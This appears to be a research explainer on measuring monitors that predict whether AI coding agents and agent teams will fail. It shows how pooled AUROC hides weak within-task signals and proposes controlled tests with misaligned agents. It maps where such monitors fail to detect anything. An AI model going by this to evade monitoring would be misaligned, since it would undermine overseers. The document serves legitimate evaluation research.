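The same agent attempted two real coding tasks ten times each, solving the easy task nine times and the hard task once. Suppose a predictor never looks at the runs and assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard task. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs.

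| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **90** |

The AUROC is 0.90, but within each task it is exactly 0.50, because every attempt has the same score and all the pairs are ties. The predictor helps identify which tasks are likely to fail but gives no information about which attempt at a task will fail.

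Within-task AUROC uses only pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. The ordinary, or pooled, figure is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks or models

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. It is 18% in the example but shrinks as tasks are added. With 100 easy and 100 hard tasks of the same kind, only 1,800 of the million pairs (0.18%) would compare attempts at the same task, and the pooled AUROC would still be 0.90.

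In the main collections that EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues studied, over 99.93% of the pairs compared attempts from different tasks or models. The remaining pairs, from the same task and model, made up less than 0.07%, so raising their AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC if the other comparisons stayed the same. The pooled AUROC therefore does not show whether a monitor can pick out the failing attempt from others at the same task.

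### What early monitors can detect

The largest of these collections has about 80,000 attempts by three Llama 3 models at coding tasks. The table compares a monitor that reads the first few turns with a predictor that uses only each model's failure rate on each task.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
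| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

In the pooled column alone, the best predictor is the one that uses no information from the run. In a second collection, with a stronger coding model, the within-task figure stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. Published monitors and probes of the models' internal states did no better early on. Overall, early monitors reached 0.50–0.55.

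Some published figures for early prediction are also too high because researchers measured them after a fixed fraction of the run, such as a quarter. Nobody can locate that point until the run ends, so using it gives the monitor information about the run's final length. One published monitor scored 0.63 by this method and 0.57 after a fixed number of turns.

Other studies support the critique. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found that two monitors of coding agents added nothing measurable to a prediction that already used task difficulty and the model's identity. Among attempts at the same task by different models, the model's identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.60–0.61 for the monitors. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports the same pattern when a model's confidence in its words is used to predict whether its answer is right. One confidence measure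 had an AUROC of 0.80 when all attempts were pooled, but only 0.58 among attempts at the same question. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a test with one attempt per problem has no same-problem pairs, so no score on it can show that a monitor learned anything from the attempt.

### When stopping a run is worthwhile

A weak signal may not be useful, because an operator who acts on it may stop a run that would have succeeded, and the team then has to start again. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues measured this trade-off by replaying recorded runs on 250 coding tasks with a fixed token budget and counting how many tasks were solved. Using the budget on the most promising tasks worked well. Adding a real monitor that could stop runs after five turns made no detectable difference, and relying on the monitor alone led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks.

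In simulations of better monitors, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. In another collection, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

These thresholds are meant to save computing costs. If a failure would leak confidential data or delete a customer's files, an operator might reasonably stop runs on much weaker evidence, because a wasted run does far less harm than the failure. A monitor can also flag a run for a person to review instead of stopping it.

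### How far the critique applies to teams

The critique relies mainly on data from single agents, most of them writing code, and it did not test AgentForesight or Dream2Discern. Teams leave more evidence in their messages, so their failures may be easier to see early. Task difficulty cannot explain all of Dream2Discern's AUROC on AFTraj-2K, since many of the failed runs are altered versions of runs that succeeded. But the Dream2Discern paper reports no within-task AUROC, so we can't tell how much difficulty contributes.

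The signal also improves as a run goes on. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found that within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten in the same set of runs. Weaker agents were easier to predict. Among 17 models in one collection, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds for teams, monitors may become less useful as models improve.

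Whether a pooled comparison is misleading depends on the decision it is used for. The past failure rate is very useful to an operator choosing which team to deploy or which tasks to give it, because that choice depends on differences between teams and tasks. It does not help the operator decide whether to stop a release that is already under way.

### Do monitors look for conflicting goals?

None of the monitors described here takes the agents' objectives, or any measure of conflict between them, as a separate input. AgentForesight and Dream2Discern use the task and the agents' messages and actions. Simpler monitors use features such as message length, repeated steps and error messages. *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns warning signs from recorded traces and their final outcomes, and *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses the observable behaviour of web-browsing agents.

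A monitor that reads messages could in principle learn to treat arguments between agents as a warning of failure. It would learn little about rivalry from the AFTraj-2K runs, though, because the agents in those teams mostly share a task, as a solver and a verifier do, and the inserted maths and coding errors are slips and skipped checks.

The closest proposal is *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026), which concerns factories and similar systems. It asks whether software could record what each operator and agent currently intends, in a form programs can compare, and detect conflicts before they cause failures. A monitor would then have the kind of information that the software company's forecaster has on Monday, updated as intentions change.

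### A fair test for conflict-based forecasts

The critique applies to forecasts based on objectives too, since teams with conflicting goals may also have harder tasks, weaker models or less information. A fair test would vary the objectives, hold the tasks, models and information fixed, and repeat each run many times.

Heo and colleagues came close to this design in their cooking experiment, which compared conditions with the same kitchen, models and random seeds and ran each condition 30 times. But they told the misaligned agent how to misbehave. To test whether a conflict of objectives predicts failure, researchers would have to give the agent a different goal and let it choose its own behaviour.

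The software company could run such a test in five steps:

1. Choose 50 past releases and define failure in the same way for all of them, such as a fifth of the changes still in review at the deadline.
2. Write two scoring rules for each release, one that rewards both agents for a sound release on time and one with the usual opposed scores. The reviewer should have the same instructions to find defects under both rules, and each agent should know equally much about the other's score.
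3. Record a probability of failure for each release under each rule.
4. Run each version 20 times with the same models and tools, using several wordings of each rule, since wording alone can change what agents do.
5. Compare failed and successful runs of the same release.

Suppose that for one release, 12 of the 20 runs with opposed scores fail, as do 2 of the 20 with shared scores. Pairing each of the 14 failed runs with each of the 26 successful ones gives 364 pairs. A forecaster who rated the opposed version as riskier would be right in 216 of these pairs, wrong in 16 and tied in 132, for an AUROC of 0.77. The difficulty of the release cannot explain this result, because it is the same for both runs in every pair. With a single release, chance could easily move the figure by 0.1, but with 50 similar releases the typical error would be under 0.02.

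This test would show whether the objectives help the company choose a scoring rule. The objectives cannot show which of the 20 runs under the same rule will fail, because the forecast is the same for all of them. To predict that, the company would need a monitor that checks for signs of conflict during the run, such as repeated objections to the same change. It should compare this monitor with an otherwise identical one that ignores those signs, using only runs of the same release under the same rule. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds the refinement of comparing scores only at the same step. Otherwise a monitor could seem to predict failure just because the runs it rated as risky had been going on for longer.
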